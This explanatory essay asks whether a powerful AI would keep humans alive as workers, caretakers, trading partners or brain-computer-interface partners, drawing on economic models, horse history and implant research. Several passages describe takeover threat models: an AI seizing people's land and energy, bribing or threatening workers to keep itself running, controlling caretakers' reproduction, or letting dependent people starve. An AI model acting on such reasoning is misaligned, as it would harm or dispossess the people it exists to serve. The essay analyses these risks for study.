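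Chakrabarti deals with this by asking the AI not to "Replace" humans, which he defines to include enslaving them, making them suffer materially more than they do now, and ruining the ecological conditions they depend on, as well as killing them. He would let the AI control the rest of the universe, and he asks it only to defer replacing humans, perhaps for several hundred years. This is a modest request, and most people would prefer the result to life in the enclosure. But an AI that kept people only as a precaution would have little reason to accept these terms, because the enclosure would serve its purpose almost as well.

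## Humans as workers, caretakers and trading partners

Today's AI systems depend on people every day. Miners dig up the metals, technicians make the chips and replace failed servers, and engineers keep the power stations running. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) jokes that a cunning AI would have arranged exactly this, persuading people to build its generators and dig its rare earths while they believe that it is serving them.

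Stock asks why an AI would want to get rid of such cheap servants, then describes how it could. It would wait about a century while people built robots able to run every factory, then switch itself off and let the people who had come to depend on it starve. He doesn't expect this to happen, but the first part of the story is plausible because companies are already trying to build robots that can do people's work.

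### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, proposes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that this dependence ends once a population of AIs could survive, copy itself and grow indefinitely if every human died. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, robots would have to maintain the power grid, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations to run them. A model able to direct all this wouldn't count as self-sufficient until somebody put it in charge of the mines and factories.

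Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median guess is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. The two compared their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*.

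Lee's main doubts are about robot bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but their hands have far less sense of touch than human hands, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for them than dancing. They also break down, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee visited a university six years earlier to see small wheeled robots deliver lunch. They worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't.

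Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but he thinks it could take decades.

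They also disagree about skills that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. He says this is because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, or that AIs will be able to work it out by trial and error.

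Lee's examples are good evidence that machines spread slowly through the physical world, but there is far more money in making AI chips than in delivering lunch. Cotra's forecast depends on AI speeding up its own spread, which has no close precedent. The gap between their forecasts matters less than it seems to for whether an AI would keep people, because an AI that expected to exist for millions of years could easily wait fifty years and then have no further use for workers.

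### People with cameras and earpieces

AI might need human bodies for some time after it stops needing human knowledge. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks a society that works this way could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

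Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if they worked alongside millions of machines. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the jobs are spread around the world. If robots can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%. He adds that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI wouldn't need humans at all, since it could keep repairing a thousand unreliable robots.

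Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody seems to have counted them, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it shrinks. Even 80 million would be only 1% of humanity. Those workers also need farmers, doctors and teachers, so an AI that relied on them would have to keep more people than it employed, but probably not everyone. Cotra worries about the number falling to a few thousand, because an AI could then bribe or threaten enough people to keep itself running.

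The earpiece also weakens the worker's bargaining position. A technician who is the only person able to fix a machine can ask for a great deal, but if a worker only follows instructions, an AI could replace them with almost anyone who has working hands.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones in this process. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the humans left. At that point, she writes, people are not worth the cost of their food or the overhead of dealing with them.

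### The caretaker proposal

An essayist writing as A. Nobody could find only one realistic way for humans to survive an AI devoted to a single goal, which was for it to keep them as caretakers in case of a disaster. A solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse might disable its robots but leave people unharmed, who could then repair the power stations and restart the AI. The AI would make them comfortable enough that they wanted it to keep running.

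This proposal is right that a backup should fail for different reasons than the main system. Ten identical robots offer little protection against a software fault they all share. But an AI could also keep robots unplugged in underground metal boxes. Most of the damage solar storms do on the ground comes from the currents they drive through long power lines, which wouldn't affect unplugged robots, and a metal box blocks most of an electromagnetic pulse. Some of the stored robots could have different chips and older software, and others could be kept on the Moon.

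Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that disables the AI's main machines, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the stored robots would then fail too. Caretakers would matter in only one case in 100,000. If they restarted the AI half the time, they would raise its chance of survival by one in 200,000. Keeping a few thousand people takes so little energy that this could still be worthwhile, but only if the chance that they would destroy the AI was lower than one in 200,000.

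The essay says that humans would at best be an extra backup alongside the AI's own, and that a ruthless AI might not tolerate even a negligible risk of revolt. It predicts that the AI would keep as few people as possible and control who had children, and it describes controlling reproduction as the most likely cause of serious conflict.

One advantage people have over stored robots is that they can reproduce without a factory. If a disaster destroyed all industry, the robots would eventually wear out, while people could farm, have children and spend centuries rebuilding. But Lee doubts that billions of people with intact machines and textbooks could restart chip production quickly, and a few thousand caretakers would have much less to work with. The caretakers would also have to survive the disaster, and Stock guesses that 95% of people would die within months if the technology they relied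 on shut down.

Useful caretakers would therefore need to know how to farm, improvise and live without the AI, but such people would be the hardest for it to control. A. Nobody sees part of the problem, warning that too much conditioning would make people useless in an emergency and that a blackout might lead them to question the AI's authority. The AI would also be switched off during the blackout, so the caretakers could decide not to turn it back on.

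### How both sides can gain from trade

Trade depends on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less of something else than a trading partner would. People could therefore trade with AI without being better than it at anything. Econlib traces the idea of comparative advantage to the economist David Ricardo, who formalised it in 1817.

Suppose a machine can make 100 doses of medicine or repair 10 cables in a day, while a woman can make 1 dose or repair 2 cables. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 doses for each cable it repairs, while she gives up only half a dose. They agree that the machine will give her 3 doses for each cable she repairs.

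- She repairs 2 cables and receives 6 doses, instead of the 1 she could have made in that day.
- The machine hands over 6 doses but saves a fifth of a day, in which it makes 20. It is 14 doses better off.

The economist Noah Smith uses this reasoning in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, an AI could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer with the same computing power. It should work as an engineer and leave medicine to a human doctor, even though the human's appointment is worth only $200. Smith argues that this holds however cheap AI becomes, as long as computing power is limited, because there will always be something more valuable for the AI to do.

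He says only that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible. Computing power limits AI but not people, but both need energy and land. The owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food, so he supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy or land.

### What a worker's field could produce instead

The example with the cables leaves out what it takes to keep the woman alive. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, or 2,000 square metres. Averaged over day, night and the seasons, each square metre receives roughly 180 watts of sunlight. Figures in Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* imply that solar panels turn about 20% of the sunlight they absorb into electricity. If panels covered half the field, leaving gaps to avoid shading one another, they would produce

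2,000 × 180 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 36,000 watts,

or 36 kilowatts. The woman's body runs on about 0.1 kilowatts.

Now suppose the AI owns the field, and each of its machines needs 1 kilowatt. If it has 36 idle machines, panels on the field would let them make 3,600 doses a day. Feeding the woman saves it at most 20, so it does better with the panels. If it has no idle machines and can't easily build any, the extra electricity is useless to it, and it does better to grow food and employ her. Trade still benefits the AI when machines are scarcer than land.

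At present, people's work is worth more than the use of the land that feeds them. Half an acre of American cropland, about enough to feed one person, rents for something like $80 a year, which many workers earn in a morning. Solar panels and chips cost far more than the land under them. But if AI learned to make machines cheaply, the field would be worth much more as a site for solar panels, while the woman's two cables a day would be worth no more than before.

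Better technology could also reduce the land that a person needs. Reflective Disequilibrium (2020) estimates that advanced solar systems covering most of Earth could produce chemical energy directly and support hundreds of trillions of people at a subsistence level, or one person for every few square metres. The woman would then compete with one machine running on perhaps 150 watts, instead of with 36 machines. She might outcompete it if her work were hard to automate, but only while she lived at a subsistence level.

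### The horses

Horses have already gone through something similar. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million eighty years later, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), and by 1960 farms had only about 3 million horses and mules. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

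For a long time, new technology created work for horses. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, and canals made transport so cheap that people moved far more goods. Railways then cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in 1830 to one by 1833. But horses still carried passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

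Horses also kept a comparative advantage after tractors arrived. In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Using the horse to plough an acre frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if that haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

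The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't stop the decline in farm horses and mules, perhaps because stables, vets and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. The decline involved less killing than people often imagine. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and in 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. A population can collapse because owners don't replace the animals that die, even if they are fond of the ones they have.

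### Why people might do better than horses

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that engines were close to a perfect substitute for horses and that AI is unlikely to be one for people. Engines outperformed horses by about the same margin at everything horses did. An AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, so people could specialise where its lead was smallest. People can also use new tools, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Tabarrok admits that this argument would weaken if robots improved quickly while AI stopped getting cleverer, because people and machines would then have more similar abilities.

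In his Economic Forces essay, the economist Brian Albrecht points out that human labour would become worthless only if nothing people bought involved human work at any stage. If AI took over all the work in 85% of the economy, and workers received 30% of spending on the rest, such as elder care and live music, labour would still earn 4.5% of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). Albrecht cites an experiment in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44% if a human had made it but by only 21% if an AI had. He also takes seriously the economist Philip Trammell's objection that AI might keep inventing goods that compete with human ones. Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market, for example, fell from half to below 20% as other drinks appeared.

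These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary automation will leave everyone unemployed. They give an AI much less reason to keep people, because they assume that humans own the AIs and decide what to buy. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would not pay extra for a paperclip because a human made it. A reader of the horse history joked that the Amish are an aligned superintelligence from the horse's point of view. The Amish still farm with horses because of their beliefs about tractors.

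### What economic models predict for wages

Matthew Barnett makes the pessimistic case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He starts with a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories, and A is the level of technology. If employers pay workers what one more of them would add to output, the wage is

a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

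Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, leaving 0.1 for land, whose supply is fixed. If AI can replace any worker, adding AIs is like adding workers. A thousandfold increase in L alone reduces the wage to 1000^(−0.4), or about 6%, of its old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by only half, and doubling technology, A, would restore it. Barnett thinks that improving technology might keep wages up for many years, but that it must eventually reach physical limits while land remains scarce.

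In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long because workers died and the survivors' labor became more valuable. AIs would remove that protection by replacing the workers who died. Barnett guesses a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which shows that people gain something from trade but not that they gain enough to buy food.

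Other economists expect automation to raise wages, at least while it is incomplete. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, studied twelve industrialised countries and estimated that further automation should raise wages in all of them while reducing workers' share of total income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) explains how both can happen. In it, σ measures how easily AI can substitute for workers. Labour's share of income falls when σ is above 1, but wages fall only when σ is above a higher threshold, 1/α, where α is a constant less than one. Between these thresholds, workers get a smaller share of a larger total income. These results don't contradict Barnett's, because in his model AI can replace workers completely.

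High wages may fall with little warning. Smith summarises a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which people remain valuable while a few tasks still require human workers. When machines take over the last of these tasks, wages suddenly fall a long way, though not to zero.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work given enough computing power. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If electricity were the only cost of computing and a kilowatt could replace the woman who repairs cables, her wage would buy about one thirty-sixth of the power her field could produce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), however, suggests that essential physical jobs might stay human for a long time, because tasks that people find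 easy, such as walking and handling objects, can take enormous amounts of computing.

Restrepo also thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power will have more important uses (Fortune, 2026). People might then keep their jobs because those jobs don't matter much, which would give an AI very little reason to look after those people.

### Property and bargaining power

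People can live without wages if they own things that bring in income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because their investments would pay them even after their labour lost its value. But many people own few investments, and the three researchers' company, Mechanize, aims to automate jobs, so it has an interest in this prediction being true. Unlike horses, though, people can own property. If the woman owned her field, she could refuse to sell it or charge the AI rent for keeping panels there.

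This works only if the AI respects her ownership. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's countries could refuse to trade, so any trade they agreed to had to leave both at least as well off. Horses never had that choice. Native Americans owned land and could bargain, but European settlers often found it more profitable to take the land than to trade with the people living on it.

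*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses a numerical example to show why an AI might take people's resources instead of trading with them. Suppose an AI wants cat videos and can make 500 with the energy a person uses to make one. Someone who makes 100 a day uses energy that the AI could turn into 50,000, so even a one-in-50,000 chance of seizing that energy is worth one video to the AI. The AI will trade peacefully only if it expects to lose more than that by attempting the theft.

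People could impose such a loss now, because an AI that seized power stations would still need humans to run them. If Cotra's guess is right, tens of millions of workers could damage it by staying at home. That threat would shrink as their number fell, and a self-sufficient AI could ignore a strike.

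## Merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces

In the proposals so far, people and the AI are separate, so the AI can compare what people offer with the resources they use. If people became part of the AI, it might have no separate group to get rid of. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ray Kurzweil have recommended some version of merging with AI. The method usually proposed is a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer and records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or both.

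### What Musk, Altman and Kurzweil propose

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces, partly because he didn't like the idea of becoming an AI's house cat. He thinks people exchange information with computers too slowly to keep up with AI, and that a link that carries more bits a second would let them live in symbiosis with it. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister (2024) quote the remark in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* to dispute it.

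In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman used "merge" more loosely. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones were directing what people did and social media feeds were determining how they felt. He said it might end with electrodes in people's brains, or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because he believed two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict unless they join the same team. The alternative he saw was for people to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

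In June 2025, Altman still expected a merge and wrote that it "happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. In May 2026, he said OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with the older post. The two statements are compatible if merging with AI counts as a way of augmenting people.

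According to R&D World, Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher, has forecast that humans will merge with AI by 2045 and expects this to expand human intelligence "a millionfold". In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to put magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and is still experimenting on mice. At the announcement, he said he wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain and described external devices as a barrier between people and AI (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

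### Three different claims

The word "merge" covers at least three claims about what an interface could do. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav takes this division from an earlier post on the subject.

The first claim is that interfaces could make people more capable. Someone might look up a fact mid-conversation without a phone, hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, or send a colleague a complicated idea without explaining it. They would still be a person using a tool. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues for going further, because it is hard to see how people could otherwise keep a collective grasp on a world full of advanced AI.

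However, niplav points out that if an implant makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. The people building more powerful AI could also buy the same implants as the people trying to make it safe, so the implants might not change which group is ahead.

The second claim is that a person and an AI could become one agent. In 2017, Musk described the AI to the blogger Tim Urban as a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and appetite, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he said. Musk expects someone whose AI solves a problem to feel that they solved it themselves, just as hungry people don't say that their limbic system is hungry.

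This describes how a merger would feel, but not why the two parts would have the same goals, which connecting them does not by itself ensure. niplav objects that a badly designed AI would be a cleverer rival to the human part, with goals of its own, whereas the limbic system is not that kind of rival to the cortex. Such an AI would have a reason to cut the human part out. Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that tying an AI to human thought would tie its motives to human ones, but also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone control over it.

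The third and most modest claim is that an interface could help an AI learn what people want, which is the machine's task in an assistance game. The AI might describe several possible outcomes and read a person's reaction to each directly from the brain. This would give it more evidence than typed answers, but somebody would still have to build an AI that used the evidence to help people.

Brain signals are also ambiguous evidence about preferences. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang distinguishes a state that software can detect from one that the person would endorse. A man may briefly resent his brother's good news and then be sincerely glad about it. An AI that acted on the resentment would misjudge what he wants, so it would still have to ask him.

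### From an electrode to a moving cursor

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor turns those spikes into movement roughly as follows:

1. Electrodes in the motor cortex, the area that controls voluntary movement, pick up small voltage changes when neurons close to them fire.
2. A chip amplifies the voltages, measures them thousands of times a second and counts the spikes at each electrode in short windows of perhaps 20 milliseconds.
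3. During calibration, the user watches a moving target and tries to follow it with a hand that no longer moves. Software records how the counts change with the direction of each attempt.
4. A decoder then uses those records to turn new counts into movement. In the simplest version, the cursor's velocity is v = W r + b, where r is the list of spike counts, W is a table of weights from the calibration and b is a constant.
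5. The user sees where the cursor goes and corrects it, as anyone does with a mouse.

One neuron might fire ten times a second when the user tries to move left and thirty times when she tries to move right. A single neuron's firing rate is noisy, but a hundred such neurons together give a good estimate of the direction she intends.

Decoding speech works similarly, with electrodes over or in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. The software estimates which speech sound the user is attempting at each moment, and a language model picks the most likely words. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the language model's statistics of English, not from the brain signals.

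A brain implant takes in far more data than it puts out. An implant with 1,024 electrodes that took 20,000 ten-bit measurements a second from each would collect about 200 megabits a second, to move a cursor that needs perhaps ten bits a second. Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* compares this with a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate even though the plate contains only a few characters. The point is correct, though Angle has an interest in making it because he runs Paradromics, which makes implants with many electrodes.

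### Writing to the brain

Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives or does something. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve and let many deaf people follow speech. Researchers have also stimulated the cortex to give users of robotic arms a sense of touch, which improved their control of the arms.

Vision implants have been less successful. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. The main companies making the implants had closed, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

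Writing information into a brain is harder than reading it out, partly because a decoder needs only a rough statistical relation between spikes and intentions, while a device that writes something specific has to produce a pattern that the particular brain will interpret correctly. This is difficult because current from one electrode usually activates many neurons at once.

Jiang argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would transfer the skill only if the beginner had matching hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice, but it probably couldn't replace it. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

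Musk's third layer needs an interface that can write to the brain well, because otherwise the AI's thoughts could reach the person only through the eyes and ears. Writing to the brain is also more dangerous than reading from it. niplav notes that people have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but brains have never had to resist an opponent that could stimulate their neurons. An interface that only reads would avoid this danger, though it would still give the AI a lot of information about the person.

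### What the devices can do now

Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in 2016, received the first Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for *Life* magazine, describes how Arbaugh had been tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth. With the implant, he could play chess and browse the web by thinking about moving the cursor.

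Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes. The company had implanted it in three people by the end of 2024 and 21 by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's announcements. Some of the electrode threads implanted in the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of his brain after the operation. Neuralink changed its methods and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also says the device has caused no serious adverse events. These are the company's own figures, and no regulator has approved the implant for general use.

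Researchers usually score cursor control by asking the user to click on highlighted squares in a grid. With N squares, C correct clicks and I incorrect ones in t seconds, the score in bits a second is

log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t.

On a grid of 900 squares, making one correct click per second with no mistakes gives a score of about 9.8 bits per second. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse. It also says that several of its participants have reached this range and that one passed 10 in his first week.

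The score depends heavily on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which used a different pointing task, able-bodied people scored only about 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a sensor headband that needs no surgery. Implants clearly score much higher than headbands, whatever the test.

Some Neuralink users have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers. Decoding attempted speech is faster, though still well below the 160 or so words a minute of a narrator reading at a comfortable pace. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (2025), Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a man with motor neurone disease had used an interface with 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He averaged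 56 words a minute, and in formal tests the software got over 99% of words right. In another 2025 study, *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis*, Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues used 253 electrodes on the surface of a woman's brain to turn her attempted speech into a synthetic voice almost immediately, at about 47 words a minute.

Neuralink's competitors differ mostly in how invasive their devices are. Synchron threads a device with 16 electrodes through a vein, without opening the skull, and had implanted it in ten people by 2025. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, and American regulators cleared it in April 2025 for up to 30 days' use at a time. Paradromics inserts 421 electrodes into the cortex and received permission for a small trial in November 2025. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech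 has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery.

### Merge Labs

Altman co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which was announced in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Its founders want to increase bandwidth and coverage of the brain by several orders of magnitude without pushing electrodes or other implants into brain tissue.

A startup backed by Sam Altman plans to use ultrasound. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and even the most aggressive implants go only a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain with a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre, one of the founders says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) explains that the method infers brain activity from changes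 in blood flow, which lag neural activity by a second or more. Because of this delay, and because it doesn't detect spikes, ultrasound would make a poor high-speed link however much of the brain it covered.

Merge Labs hopes to solve this with proteins that would join the neurons and make their activity visible to ultrasound. It hasn't said how it would deliver them, but gene therapy is the obvious way. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first devices might sit on the membrane around the brain, which would mean opening the skull, although press reports often describe the technology as non-invasive. Alex Blania, another founder, says the work still carries a lot of scientific risk and will probably take many years.

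### How fast people think

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. This suggests that proponents of high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces are wrong to assume that people have much more to communicate than they can say or type.

Their method is to count how many different things a person could do in a given time and take the logarithm. A good typist copying a manuscript produces two words a second. At five characters a word and about one bit a character, since English is so predictable, that comes to

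2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

Finger speed might limit typing, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record-holder studied his for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in around 12 bits a second, a rate his hands did little to limit. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is equivalent to about 5 bits a second.

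Some of their other figures are higher. Reading comes to between 28 and 45 bits a second, and object recognition to between 30 and 50. Speech comes to 39 in one study but only 13 by the method they used for typing, which accounts for more of the predictability of English. "About 10" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and 40 would also be defensible.

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people think much faster than they can express themselves. A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and this can feel like being able to do them all at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of a brain implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes connected them.

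### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei said that counting the unconscious control of movement would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (*The New York Times*, reproduced in New Savanna, 2024). Conscious tasks matter more here, because an AI would gain little from receiving data faster about how somebody keeps their balance.

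Angle also argues that counting the bits in a person's decisions leaves out much of the experience. Describing posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. He imagines a carnival game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision is worth one bit, but the player also sees the picture, feels the ball and adjusts his aim. A paralysed player could score just as well by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss the fun of playing.

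This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't support Musk's argument, because a richer experience of basketball would not help anyone keep up with a superintelligence.

Zheng and Meister also question reports of seeing a whole scene in rich detail or remembering a page like a photograph. They argue that sharp vision covers only a small area around the point of gaze, and that anyone with a photographic memory should be winning memory contests. They calculate that an artist who draws cities after a 45-minute helicopter flight would have taken in about 4 bits a second, even if he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles.

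The objection that would help Musk most is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they could miss a faster stream of thought that never shows up in behaviour. Jiang accepts in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that nobody has measured how large this stream might be. He doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies and the timing of brain rhythms has hardly changed across mammals whose brains differ thousands of times in size. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't directly measure the speed of hidden thought.

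Some evidence suggests that people can't run many fast streams of thought in parallel. Chess grandmasters would benefit greatly from considering a hundred moves at once, yet they consider them one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests that neural engineering may never overcome this limit.

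### What a faster link would change

If thinking is the bottleneck, the benefit of a faster link depends on how slow the old one was. Suppose an email takes T minutes to think out and E minutes to write down, one after the other. A link that is k times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of

(T + E) / (T + E/k).

An existing brain implant could help someone who can barely type far more than a hypothetical link a thousand times faster than typing would help an ordinary typist. A 300-word email that needs ten minutes of thought takes 15 minutes for someone who types 60 words a minute. The hypothetical link would cut that to just over ten minutes, making her about 1.5 times as fast. Someone who can manage only five words a minute with a mouth stick needs 70 minutes for the same email. At the 56 words a minute that Card's participant averaged with an implant, he would need a little over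 15 minutes, making him more than four times as fast.

Faster links are possible. In 2025 Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second from its implant in sheep. Its researchers played the animals sequences of tones and measured how well they could identify the tones from activity in the hearing area of the brain. This shows how much information the hardware can carry, but the sheep were not choosing what to send.

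Even if the true limit on human thought were 50 bits a second, a perfect brain-computer link would make people only five times as fast as a good typist. An AI model that writes 75 words a second already produces about 375 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method, and its owner can run thousands of copies. As for input to the brain, the eyes already take in over a gigabit a second, and people use very little of it.

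Better AI also reduces the bandwidth that people need. If an AI assigns probability P to what its user wants, she needs to supply only about log₂(1/P) bits to confirm it. For one of a thousand equally likely requests, that is about 10 bits, which a person can convey in about a second. If the AI is already 50% sure, one bit is enough. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed woman whose robot needs only the words "sip beer" because it can work out the movements. As the AI gets to know her better, a faster link would add less, but she would also contribute less.

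A link with more bandwidth could still collect things a person never chooses to express, such as confusion, tiredness or a word they considered and rejected. A tutor would teach better if it noticed confusion immediately. Such signals would also help an AI learn what people want, although people may not endorse everything the signals reveal. But collecting them is more like observing someone closely than merging with them.

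Many patients want something other than speed. In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, a retired surgeon who had lost much of his language after a stroke said he wanted to talk effortlessly to his wife, children and friends, and to convey emotion. He did not want to dictate operating notes again. He cheerfully agreed that he would accept superhuman abilities too when asked.

### Implants and AI at different speeds

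Even a useful merger would have to arrive in time. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Electrode counts in human implants have grown at a similar rate, from about 100 in the first long-term users in 2004 to about 1,000 in Arbaugh twenty years later, or one doubling every six years. At that rate, an implant would have a million electrodes in about 2084, far fewer than the brain's 86 billion neurons.

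Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models had grown four to five times a year over much of the same period. In the six years it takes for the number of electrodes in implants to double, computing power growing fourfold a year increases by a factor of about 4,000. Neither number measures usefulness directly, but the choice of measure can't explain such a large difference.

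Implants have improved faster in other ways. In 2023 the best system for decoding speech from a large vocabulary got nearly a quarter of words wrong at 62 words a minute. Card's participant was no faster two years later, but the software got fewer than 1% of words wrong. The number of Neuralink patients grew sevenfold in about 13 months. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Musk wrote at the end of 2025 that the company would begin high-volume production in 2026 and automate nearly all of the surgery. Even at a million operations a year, implants would take eight years to reach 0.1% of humanity.

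However, advanced AI could speed up the development of implants. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says AI will accelerate bioengineering, neuroscience and device design, and help interpret noisy signals. Language models already help turn decoded speech sounds into accurate sentences. An AI that understood the brain much better than people do might also find a way to read from or write to it without electrodes or ultrasound, in which case the past trend would be a poor guide to future progress.

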